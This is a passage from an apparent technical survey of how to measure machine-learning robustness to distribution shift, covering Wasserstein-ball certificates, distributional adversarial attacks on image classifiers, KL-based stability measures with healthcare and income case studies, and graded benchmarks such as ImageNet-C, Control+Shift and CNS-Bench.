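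Wasserstein balls also avoid the problem that Hu and colleagues raised with divergence balls, where the worst-case error depends only on the held-out error. Suppose a second network also classifies all four images correctly, but each image is 0.17 from an error. The second network has the same average distance as the first, but its accuracy under the average budget is 71% instead of 35%, because it has no images that a small change would flip.

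The W_∞ ball is unsuitable for measuring changes in proportion. In the winter mix, some probability has to move a distance of 1, from day to night, and that is the longest move. The longest move would still be 1 if only one image in a million changed from day to night. An adversarial test with a cap below 1 covers neither case, and a network that withstands every such attack may still do worse in winter.

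A test with a large enough cap does give some protection against an average budget. If the average move is ρ, at most a share ρ/a of the data can move farther than a. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses this to derive, for every cap a,

$$\text{error on }Q\;\le\;\text{adversarial error at cap }a\;+\;\frac{\rho}{a}.$$

For the four images, the best choice is a cap just under 0.2. The adversarial error is then 50% and the second term is 25%, which gives a bound of 75%. The true worst case is 65%. A developer with proven adversarial accuracies at several caps can turn them into a certificate for the W₁ ball without further testing.

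### Certificates from a price on movement

For a real network, nobody knows the exact distance from an image to the nearest error. The simplest certificate instead uses a bound on how steep the loss can be. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) sets out the result: if moving an input by one unit never raises the loss by more than K, the worst-case risk over a W₁ ball of radius ρ exceeds the ordinary risk by at most Kρ. The provable values of K for deep networks tend to be enormous, because K is determined by the steepest point anywhere among the possible inputs.

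Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, put a price λ on movement instead of a limit. The attacker may move an input anywhere but pays λ times the squared distance:

$$\phi_\lambda(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(f(x'),y)-\lambda\,\|x'-x\|^2\big\}.$$

The price and the limit are linked by a duality result, which for the W₂ ball reads

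$$R_\rho(f)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda(x,y)]\big\}.$$

The right-hand side is a minimum over penalties, so any single penalty gives a valid upper bound. For the four images, with W₁ and a penalty of 5 per unit of plain distance, turning the first image into an error adds 1 and subtracts 0.1, for a net gain of 0.9. The second image yields 0.7, and moving either of the other two yields no net gain. The average net gain is 0.40 and the budget term is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the bound is 65%, which is the exact worst case. A penalty of 10 gives a valid but looser bound of 80%.

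The formula still requires a search for the move that maximizes the loss minus the penalty. Sinha and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. They make the search tractable by requiring the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the penalty weight λ is at least L, the loss minus the penalty is concave, and if λ is greater than L, it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. ReLU units break the smoothness condition because their slope jumps at zero, but ELU units can satisfy it because they round off that corner.

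A high penalty on moving inputs keeps the moves small, so the method guarantees only small to moderate robustness. On MNIST, the chosen penalty met the condition for 98% of the training images; for the rest, gradient ascent might have missed a worse move. On synthetic data, the certificate was close to the measured worst-case loss near the radius achieved in training. The trained network did worse against large perturbations than networks trained with other adversarial methods. Extending the guarantee from a sample to P adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Sinha and colleagues left this term out of their plots and acknowledge that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest applying the duality to a ball around the test set, which removes the term but gives a guarantee only for that sample.

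The certificate bounds the loss, which for these networks is usually cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove that, at every radius above zero, a network with almost 100% worst-case error can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than a network with 0% worst-case error. With ten classes, a network that gives the right class slightly more than 10% and the others slightly less is correct, but its loss is about 2.30. A network that gives the right class slightly less than 50% and the rest to one wrong class makes an error with a loss of only about 0.69. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower worst-case error had the higher worst-case cross-entropy. The certificate still limits the error rate, because every error has a loss of at least 0.69. A certified loss of 0.2 therefore means an error rate of at most 29%.

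Newer certificates relax the conditions on the loss. Chu's applies even to losses with jumps and corners. For each distance t, it finds the largest rise in loss that moving any one data point by at most t can cause. The lowest concave curve above these values, evaluated at t = ρ, bounds the rise in W₁ worst-case risk. In Chu's regression experiments, a simplified version computed layer by layer gave tighter bounds than the steepness method.

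Chu's bound can be useless for right-or-wrong scoring. Its curve for the four images reaches 100% at a distance of 0.02 because the bound treats every image as if it were as fragile as the first. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also avoids assumptions about steepness. Its bounds depend on the number of small balls needed to cover the input space, which is astronomically large for raw images. It concludes that robustness at a given radius on test data typically requires training at a larger radius.

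### Certificates from random noise

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the problem of steep networks by changing the model. Their model adds fresh random noise to each input and classifies the noisy version. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, the accuracies of this randomised model on P and Q differ by at most

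$$\psi(\rho)=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)\qquad\text{whenever } W_1(P,Q)\le\rho.$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. At a radius of σ/4, the guaranteed accuracy is 10 percentage points below the accuracy on P. It is 20 points below at σ/2 and 38 points below at σ.

The proof uses total variation. Adding noise to two images a distance t apart gives two overlapping distributions of noisy images, whose total variation distance is ψ(t). For any network, the chance of a correct answer differs between these distributions by at most ψ(t). If the images of P are paired with those of Q so that the average distance is at most ρ, the average difference in accuracy is at most the average of ψ over the pairs. Because ψ is concave, this average cannot exceed ψ(ρ), however unevenly the distances are spread.

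The guarantee requires no assumptions about the network and takes little compute to obtain. Kumar and colleagues certified a model in about 25 seconds from 100,000 noisy samples, at 99.9% confidence. But the guarantee holds only for the model with the noise, which makes images harder to recognise. With a larger σ, accuracy falls more slowly with distance but is usually lower at distance zero.

### Accuracy under uneven attacks

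A certificate bounds the damage from above. An attack bounds it from below by exhibiting a bad distribution inside the ball. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, built attacks for shared budgets from a first-order approximation of the worst-case risk:

$$R_\rho(f)=R_P(f)+\rho\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\,\big\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}+o(\rho),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

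The gradient shows how fast the loss rises as the input changes, and the starred norm measures the steepest rise per unit of the chosen distance. The bracket is the average steepness over the data for W_∞, where q is 1, and the root mean square steepness for W₂, where q is 2. If the loss has steepness 1 at one image and 3 at another, the average is 2 and the root mean square is about 2.24. The W₂ budget does more damage because it is shared across inputs, which lets the attacker move inputs farther where the loss is steeper.

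The last term, o(ρ), becomes negligible only as the radius approaches zero, so Chu stresses that the formula is not an upper bound. Bai and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on accuracy from the formula, and at a radius of 8/255 that bound exceeded the accuracy measured under attack for some networks.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by adversarial robustness. When each pixel of every image could change by at most 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66%. When 8/255 was instead the limit on the root-mean-square size of the changes across images, accuracy fell to 45.46%. With Euclidean distance between images and a radius of ½, accuracy was 75.78% under the per-image limit and 61.69% under the root-mean-square limit.

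The measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. With a loss that is standard in ordinary attacks, accuracy under the shared budget of 8/255 was 79.00%, higher than under the stricter cap. The shared budget allows every perturbation that the cap allows, so its true worst-case accuracy cannot be higher, and the attack had failed to find the worst case. Bai and colleagues fixed this by using none of the budget on images that the network already misclassifies.

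Le and colleagues later found distributions inside the same kind of ball on which accuracy is lower. Their method searches near each image for an input that the network misclassifies, then uses the knapsack rule to divide the budget among the images. On one CIFAR-10 network with the W₂ budget, it reduced accuracy to 25.19%, compared with 46.71% for Bai and colleagues' attack. The next table gives the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached on one network per data set. The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

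| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| Cap on every image (W_∞) | 55.54% | 27.68% | 25.26% |
| Root-mean-square budget (W₂) | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |
| Average budget (W₁) | 12.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Every figure is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a better attack could reduce the figure. The rows also model very different threats. A cap on each image suits a forger who alters one road sign at a time, if larger changes would be noticed. The shared budget suits an attacker who can choose which images to alter and by how much. Neither models a switch to a new camera, because the changes it causes are not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

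### Why a small pixel radius misses ordinary shifts

Suppose a replacement camera makes every pixel brighter by a tenth of the full range, and no pixel reaches the maximum. A person would label the images exactly as before. Measured by the largest change in any pixel, the distance is 0.1, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. For CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers, the Euclidean distance is 5.5, eleven times the radius of ½. Pairing the original and brightened images differently cannot reduce either distance, because the average brightness of the whole collection has risen by a tenth of the full range.

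A certificate at the usual radius therefore doesn't cover this camera, although it does cover faint noise patterns that no camera produces. The mismatch is worse for a change of country, where the buildings, vehicles and road markings differ and an image from one place has no obvious counterpart in the other. A radius large enough to include such shifts also includes distributions in which images have changed into pictures of something else but kept their old labels, so the calculation may count a correct prediction as an error.

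It is hard to verify from samples that Q lies inside the ball, even when the shift is small. Bai and colleagues use a result that bounds the expected Wasserstein distance between N samples and the distribution they were drawn from by a constant times N^(−1/n), where n is the number of values in an input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as many samples.

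### Distances over transformations and learned features

The mathematics does not require measuring distance in pixels, so we can choose a distance under which ordinary changes are small. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two images as the size of the adjustment that turns one into the other. In their colour shift, three numbers set how many times to double the red, green and blue values, and the image is then rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. Doubling red and halving green is the adjustment (1, −1, 0), which has length about 1.41. The model's random noise is then a random colour shift, and the formula with erf applies unchanged.

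Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested colour shifts, hue shifts, and changes in brightness and saturation. The certified accuracy was often higher than an ordinary network's accuracy on randomly transformed images. For hue, rotating the colours beforehand did not affect the noise, so the certified accuracy was the same at every radius. For colour shifts, a model that uses one randomly chosen channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1% at every radius, because scaling a single channel and then rescaling it to the same maximum gives back the original image. This model gets its robustness from ignoring how the channels compare, which would make it poorly suited to telling a red traffic light from a green one.

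These distances are easy to interpret because a radius of 1 corresponds to doubling one channel. But someone has to choose the transformations in advance, and two images are infinitely far apart if no allowed adjustment turns one into the other. A real replacement camera also changes sharpness, noise and field of view, so its images would lie outside every ball. Kumar and colleagues themselves doubt that predefined distances suit changes in weather, facial expressions or user preferences.

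Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, use the training data to choose the directions in which to perturb each input. Their method finds the input's 500 nearest training examples and the directions in which these differ most. It then makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each in proportion to those differences, and classifies them. If the classifier assigns a large enough share of the copies to one class, the method's prediction stays the same throughout an ellipsoid around the input, which is longer in the directions where the neighbours vary more.

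On a task of recognising smiles in photographs of faces, the new method's certified accuracy at noise level 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for equal noise in all directions. In a space of learned concepts for ImageNet pictures, the figures were 63.8% and 0%. The main results use only 100 test examples. The two methods also add different amounts of noise at the same noise level, because the new method scales its noise by the spread of the neighbours. Its ellipsoid has no width outside the directions it retains. The higher percentages therefore refer to a differently shaped region, which may leave out many changes that the ordinary ball includes.

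The guarantee is also limited under distribution shift because the proof keeps the shape of the noise fixed while the input moves. In use, a changed image would have its own neighbours and its own noise, which the guarantee does not cover. The neighbours also come from the training data, so if no training photograph came from a night camera, night-time changes may lie along directions in which the neighbours barely differ, where the ellipsoid is thin or flat. Finally, each certificate holds for a single input, and a statement about a Wasserstein ball would require one distance that applies to all inputs.

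Niazi and colleagues also add noise to learned features, including those of CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a common space. Two photographs of the same street can have similar features even when every pixel differs, and features have far fewer dimensions than images. But a feature distance of 0.3 is meaningful only for the network that computed it, and another network may order the same shifts differently. A guarantee in feature space also applies only after the features have been computed, so it doesn't cover a change of a few pixels that greatly changes the features. If the feature network represents night images poorly, it may give dark images with and without a pedestrian nearly the same features, and the measured shift will be small just where the detector is most likely to fail.

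## Robustness as the smallest shift that makes performance unacceptable

All the certificates so far require someone to choose a radius. A hospital can usually state what error rate would be unacceptable, but hardly anyone there could say whether next year's patients will lie at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 or of 1 from this year's. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) instead starts with a limit on the expected loss and defines a model's stability as the smallest distance from P at which its expected loss can reach that limit.

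The reasoning comes from causal inference. Researchers came to trust that smoking causes lung cancer partly because a hidden cause, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain away the link. They could judge this without knowing in advance how strong hidden causes tend to be.

### The nearest harmful distribution

Let L be the model's loss on a random case and c the limit, which lies above the average loss under P. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, stability is

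$$I_c=\inf_{Q}\{KL(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L]\ge c\}.$$

This measure is the inverse of worst-case risk as a function of radius. If the stability at limit c is 0.3, then c is the highest expected loss in the ball of radius 0.3. A full plot of worst-case risk against radius would contain the same information. The only difference is that the user supplies a loss limit instead of a radius.

The definition asks for a search over all distributions, but a search over one number, λ ≥ 0, is enough. For each λ, let Q_λ be the distribution that gives every case the weight e^{λL}/E_P[e^{λL}] relative to P. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any Q,

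$$KL(Q\,\|\,P)=KL(Q\,\|\,Q_\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda L}].$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and E_Q[L] is at least c for every harmful Q. Every harmful distribution therefore lies at a distance of at least λc − log E_P[e^{λL}], whichever λ we pick. If some Q_λ has an expected loss of exactly c, its distance equals this bound, because the first term vanishes. Hence

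$$I_c=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda c-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda L}]\},$$

a result that Namkoong and colleagues take from a 1976 paper by Donsker and Varadhan.

The weights are exponential because of how the divergence depends on them. Making a case slightly more common raises the expected loss in proportion to its loss L, and raises the divergence in proportion to the logarithm of its current weight, plus a constant. At the harmful distribution with the smallest divergence, no shift of probability between cases can reduce the divergence while keeping the expected loss the same, so the logarithm of the weight must be a linear function of the loss.

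Suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the limit is 2. Then E_P[e^{λL}] = 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1, and the stability is the maximum of 2λ + log(1 − λ). The maximum is at λ = ½, which gives 1 − log 2, or about 0.307. The nearest harmful distribution is exponential with mean 2. Compared with P, it makes cases with a loss near 0 half as common, cases with a loss of 2 1.36 times as common, and cases with a loss of 10 74 times as common.

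If each prediction is simply right or wrong, stability, like the worst-case error, depends only on the held-out error. Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by letting only some variables shift and taking L to be the expected error given those variables. In the pedestrian example, let only the day–night mix change and set the error limit at 20%. Network A, with 5% error by day and 30% by night, reaches the limit when night images make up 60% of the data, which gives it a stability of 0.38. Network B has 11% error on both kinds of image, so no mix takes it to 20% and its stability is infinite.

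### Three healthcare models with nearly the same accuracy

To test the measure, Namkoong and colleagues took the position of an analyst in 2015 predicting whether a low-income American has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. They used the National Health Interview Survey, which had 396 variables per person and data up to 2018, so they could use later years as a check. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), and a LightGBM model (which adds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes).

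They allowed shifts only in a short list of core variables, including sex, employment, education and home visits by health professionals. For each classifier, they used a second model to predict the chance of an error from these variables, as Li and colleagues do, and computed the stability of the predicted errors on 5% of the 2015 data. They set the error limit at 44%, about three times LightGBM's error.

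| | Accuracy, 2015 | Stability | Accuracy in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 85.13% | 0.638 | fell substantially |
| Random forest | 84.71% | 0.709 | held steady |
| Logistic regression | 84.97% | 0.965 | held steady |

LightGBM had the best accuracy but the lowest stability, and it remained the least stable at limits from 28% to 50%. It relied heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed considerably over the years. LightGBM later failed, and its low stability was already measurable from 2015 data alone.

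The sizes of the gaps were less informative. Logistic regression was more stable than the random forest by 0.256, yet the two did about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for comparisons this fine. The random forest, whose performance held up in later years, was more stable than LightGBM by only 0.071. With three models, a random ranking would also have put LightGBM last one time in three.

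A second test included a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It used a simulated queue with three kinds of job, where each job's cost grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. The network had the lowest average cost, 1,869. The average was 1,904 for a simple rule based on how fast each job's cost is rising and how quickly the server can finish it. With the cost limit set at about twice the network's average, the rule was more stable than the network (0.236 versus 0.225), and the gap widened at higher limits. The rule also did better in simulations where arrivals surged or service slowed down.

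### Why large losses need more data

To estimate stability, one replaces the expectation under P with an average over n observed losses and searches for the best λ. But the average of e^{λL} depends on the largest losses, and more so as the limit rises.

With the exponential losses from before and a limit of 4, the nearest harmful distribution has mean 4. Under that distribution, 8.2% of cases have a loss above 10. Under P, only about one case in 22,000 has a loss that high, so most samples of 10,000 contain none. A sample with too few extreme cases makes the system look more stable than it is. If no observed loss reaches the limit, the estimate is infinite.

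Namkoong and colleagues prove how fast the error of the estimate can shrink for losses whose tail falls off roughly like e^{−σt}. Apart from logarithmic factors, the rate is

$$n^{-\min\left(\frac12,\ \frac{\alpha}{\sigma c}\right)},$$

where α, between ½ and 1, describes the shape of the distribution. Up to a limit of 2α/σ the error shrinks like that of an ordinary average, and halving it takes four times the data. Beyond that the exponent falls. With α = 0.9, σ = 1 and a limit of 4, halving the error takes about 22 times the data. They also prove that no other method of estimation can do better over this class of distributions. If the distributions may differ even slightly in σ, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/log n, and going from a thousand cases to a million would then only halve it.

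Error rates cannot exceed 1, so these slow rates do not apply to them in the long run, but informative cases are still scarce. In the healthcare study, the average error can reach 44% only if people with a predicted error of at least 44% become much more common, and they were a minority of an already small sample.

### Moving cases as well as reweighting them

Network B's infinite stability would be little comfort if a new camera blurred every image. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let a shift do two things to each case, which are to move its input from x to x′ and to change its weight from 1 to w. The label stays fixed, the weights must average 1, and the charge for each case is

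$$\theta_1\,w\,\|x'-x\|^2+\theta_2\,(w\log w-w+1).$$

Averaged over the data, the second part is θ₂ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Stability is now the smallest average charge that raises the weighted loss to the limit. The dual again needs a search over one number, h:

$$\sup_{h\ge0}\Big\{hc-\theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_P\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\theta_2}\max_{x'}\big[h\,\ell(f(x'),y)-\theta_1\|x'-x\|^2\big]\Big)\Big\}.$$

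An infinite θ₁ forbids movement and, with θ₂ = 1, recovers the stability measure of Namkoong and colleagues. An infinite θ₂ forbids reweighting. Finding the maximum inside the brackets requires the same search that Sinha and colleagues perform for their certificates. If the search misses the worst move, the computed stability is too high.

The nearest errors to the four correctly classified images from the previous section lie 0.02, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.4 away. Suppose the limit is 50% error, θ₁ is 100 and θ₂ is 1. Reweighting alone can never produce an error, so stability without movement is infinite. Turning the first two images into errors by movement alone takes a shift of size 0.100. The smallest shift that reaches the limit combines movement and reweighting and has size 0.090. It raises the first image's share of the data from 25% to 31%, then turns all of that image's probability and about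 four-fifths of the second's into errors. A different θ₁ changes all these numbers. θ₁ and θ₂ determine how much altering inputs counts relative to altering proportions, and the user has to choose this weighting, much as the user of a ball has to choose ρ.

Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training a small neural network, with 16 hidden units, to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. Adversarial training and a method that gives exponentially more weight to high losses both produced higher stability than ordinary training. The adversarially trained network was more stable than the other when the measure gave a small penalty to moving data points, and less stable when it gave a small penalty to reweighting them. Data on health insurance and COVID-19 deaths gave a similar pattern. Each method trains against almost exactly the kind of change that the corresponding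 version of the measure counts, so these results check the measure's consistency but are not evidence about real shifts.

Their comparison of features is more useful. If only one feature can shift, the stability shows how much the model depends on that feature. With an error limit of 40%, a logistic regression and a neural network had similar accuracies on the income task (82% and 83%), but the network was more sensitive to its input features. On the insurance task, the network was more accurate (71% against 67%) and less sensitive, so simpler models are not always more stable.

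In both tasks the models were notably sensitive to the variable that marks a person as American Indian, so Blanchet and colleagues checked accuracy by race. The income network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% in the worst group. Adversarial training on that one variable raised the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial variables did. Among 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, the models depended heavily on age. The logistic regression tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old regardless of their symptoms, and training a separate model for each age group gave much better-balanced predictions for both.

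### Using a tolerable loss to combine language models

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use a tolerable loss to decide how much weight each of eight language models should get when they classify texts together. They consider only changes in class frequencies, and minimise the fragility κ, the smallest number for which

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le c+\kappa\,KL(Q\,\|\,P)\quad\text{for every such } Q.$$

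Fragility, κ, comes from the same dual as stability. As λ grows from zero, λc − log E_P[e^{λL}] rises from zero to a peak, whose height is the stability, and then falls back to zero at λ = 1/κ. For the exponential example with limit 2, κ is about 1.26.

The table compares these weights with weights chosen to minimize average loss and others chosen to minimize worst-case loss. In the first two rows, the test set contains only the class that is hardest for the models.

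| Accuracy | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, hardest class | 28.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| Questions by type, hardest class | 67.1% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| News headlines, worst later year | 76.8% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Minimising fragility performs best in every row. Its margin over average-loss weights is 8 points on the film reviews, where the label shift is artificial and exactly the kind the method assumes, but only 0.4 points on the headlines, where the data shifted naturally between 2012–2015 and 2016–2018. On the film reviews, loosening the limit improved accuracy under severe shift, up to a point, but lowered it when there was no shift.

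### Whether a given stability is enough

Stability measured with Kullback–Leibler divergence leaves out every input that P never produces, such as the thermal images, so no finite stability guarantees the model's performance on them. Namkoong and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because they look at the distribution of losses, which often covers a long continuous range. A thermal image may well cause a loss that some night image has already caused. The divergence between the two loss distributions is then finite, and any shift that raises the average loss to the limit must have a divergence at least as large as the stability. But measuring that divergence requires the losses on thermal images, and averaging those losses gives the model's performance directly.

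For shifts within the support of P, the user still has to judge whether 0.638 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural) is a large shift. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) puts a similar measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is e^{−KL} for the smallest shift that brings a statistic, such as the slope of a fitted line, to zero. Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. Keeping only a share s of the population is a shift of exactly log(1/s) nats. On this scale, LightGBM's stability of 0.638 nats becomes 0.53, so its nearest harmful shift is as large as one that discards 47% of the population.

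Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply the s-value to Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that give almost the same fitted line and the same p-value of 0.002. In the second set, the points lie on a curve, so changing how often each x occurs can flatten the fitted line, and the s-value for such shifts is 0.63. In the first set, the s-value is 0.465 for shifts of any kind but zero if only the distribution of x may change. The p-value does not distinguish the two sets because it measures only sampling uncertainty.

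As a rule of thumb, they treat s-values above 0.6 as a warning, but add that the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. All three healthcare models would pass, including the one whose accuracy later fell. The rule was meant for judging whether a statistic keeps its sign, while the limit for the healthcare models was a tripling of their error, so passing did not guarantee steady accuracy.

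Comparing an expected shift with a network's stability shows whether the shift could be harmful, and expected shifts are easiest to measure when few things change. A shift smaller than the stability is safe, but a larger one may or may not do harm. With an error limit of 20%, network A's stability is 0.38. The winter mix is at a distance of 0.028, so an ordinary winter will not push the error past the limit. With a limit of 12%, the stability is only 0.018, and the winter mix pushes the error past the limit. The summer mix is even farther away than the winter mix, but it lowers the error.

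Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to other decisions. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* computes how far patients' outcomes would have to shift in a new population before a trial no longer supported its conclusion about a treatment. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* finds the smallest change to a model's learned distribution that would alter a single prediction.

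*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) also proposes a way to judge which shifts are plausible. It concerns companies that question language models instead of consumers, and computes how much the models' answers would have to differ from those of real people with the same characteristics to reverse a conclusion. It compares this tipping point with the covariate shift, which can be measured without asking the real consumers anything. The covariate shift serves as a maximum because Jin and colleagues found in 2025 that concept shift is typically no larger. Concept shift can still exceed it, because labels can change while the inputs stay the same, as in the example of the cats and dogs.

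## Robustness as a curve over shifts of increasing strength

Worst-case risk and stability both concern the most harmful shift of a given size, which may never occur. A developer who expects fog can instead test the pedestrian detector on images with increasing amounts of fog. The developer can then plot a curve of accuracy against severity, the setting that controls how much the test data differ from the training data.

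Suppose two detectors both have 5% error in clear weather and 35% in thick fog. The first detector's error rises steadily as the fog thickens, while the second's stays at 5% until visibility drops below 100 metres and then rises abruptly. Both get the same score on a test set of thick fog, and both have the same worst-case error over a divergence ball, because that depends only on the held-out error. Yet an operator could use the second detector in light fog and switch it off when visibility drops to 100 metres, whereas the first has no such threshold.

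The curve requires labelled data at every severity. It measures robustness only to the kind of shift being varied, so a detector that works in fog may still fail in snow.

### Five levels of corruption in ImageNet-C

The best-known graded test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They corrupted the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The test measures average performance, unlike tests of adversarial robustness.

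Because some corruptions are harder than others, they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With E(s, c) as the error rate on corruption c at level s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)}.$$

Relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the more recent ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 77% but a relative corruption error of 105%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more. Both scores add up the errors at the five severity levels, so they don't show how error changes as the corruption gets stronger.

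### Control+Shift and the robustness slope

The strength of a blur is easy to control, but many real shifts look nothing like blur. Collected photographs provide more realistic shifts of unknown severity. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, tried to combine control with realism by generating both the training and the test images.

Their generator is EDM, a diffusion model that turns a vector of random noise into an image. They use a deterministic version, so the same vector and class always give the same image, and a small change to the vector changes the image gradually. The vector has as many numbers as the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10-style images. They create a distribution shift by drawing the training vectors from one region and the test vectors from another. They choose these regions in three ways.

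| Shift | Training vectors | Test vectors | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend | a hemisphere | a region that grows beyond the hemisphere's edge | angle past the edge |
| Overlap | a hemisphere | a hemisphere of the same size, rotated | angle of rotation |
| Truncation | a normal distribution with reduced spread | normal distributions with larger spread | the spread |

Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as the part of the shifted distribution's support that lies outside the training distribution's support:

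$$\mathcal I=1-\frac{|\operatorname{supp}(P)\cap\operatorname{supp}(Q)|}{|\operatorname{supp}(Q)|}.$$

A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce. If it can produce every input, the support is instead a set that holds 99% of the probability. Rotating a hemisphere by 45° moves a quarter of it outside the original hemisphere, which gives an intensity of 0.25.

This definition ignores proportions. The winter mix of day and night images has an intensity of zero because it contains the same kinds of image as the training mix. Friedman and Chowers acknowledge this but consider the definition suitable for image collections, in which almost every image is different.

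The overlap in their data is also much smaller than the angles suggest. They sample from a hemisphere by taking the point halfway between a random direction and a fixed one. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to any fixed one, so nearly all the training vectors are between 43° and 47° from the fixed direction, in a thin band that doesn't fill the hemisphere. Rotating the fixed direction by 10° moves the vectors by about ten times their spread in the direction of the move, so hardly any test vectors land among the training vectors. By the 99% rule, the intensity is therefore close to 1 at all but the smallest settings.

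Nobody can compute the intensity from a finite set of images anyway, so Friedman and Chowers also use the nearest-neighbour distance. It is the average distance from each of the M shifted images to the closest training image:

$$D_{NN}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\min_{i}\;d(x'_j,x_i),$$

where x′ is a shifted image, x a training image and d a distance between images. If images consisted of a single brightness value, with training images at 0.2 and 0.5 and shifted images at 0.3 and 0.9, the two gaps would be 0.1 and 0.4 and the distance 0.25. The measure needs no labels, but it differs from the statistical distances described earlier. Ten thousand copies of one training image are at nearest-neighbour distance zero from the training set, although their total variation distance from P is close to 1.

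The robustness slope is the slope of a line fitted to the change in accuracy as this distance grows. A slope of zero means the network is completely robust to the shift, and a steep negative slope means accuracy falls quickly.

Friedman and Chowers trained a range of common classifiers on the generated images. All lost accuracy under all three shifts, even though the shifted images look much like the training images to a person. On the CIFAR-10 versions, accuracy fell roughly linearly as nearest-neighbour distance increased. Augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, raised the accuracy of every network tested on the extend shift and made it fall less steeply, but a drop of around 10% remained.

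ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, lost just as much accuracy under the overlap shift after training on twice as many images from the same region. It lost none when its training images came from the whole noise space, but in that case the test involves almost no shift, because the training set already contains images like the test images. Friedman and Chowers suggest that augmentation similarly widens the range of training images and so reduces the effective shift. A flatter slope may therefore mean that the altered training images lie closer to the test images, not that the network performs better at a given distance.

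### Failure points in CNS-Bench

The angle of a hemisphere in noise space has no everyday meaning. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built dials for 14 recognisable shifts, of which eight are styles, such as cartoon or pencil sketch, and six are weather conditions, such as snow or fog. They started with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and trained a small set of additional weights for each combination of shift and object class. With θ as the generator's own weights, the image at scale s comes from a generator with weights

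$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}.$$

The benchmark has 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes, at six scales s from 0 to 2.5. For example, an image might show a fox at s = 0 and the same fox in deeper snow as s rises. The additional weights are active only during the last 75% of the generation steps, which keeps the composition roughly the same.

The failure point of an image is the smallest scale at which a classifier f no longer gives the correct class c:

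$$s^*=\min\{s: f(X(s))\neq c\},$$

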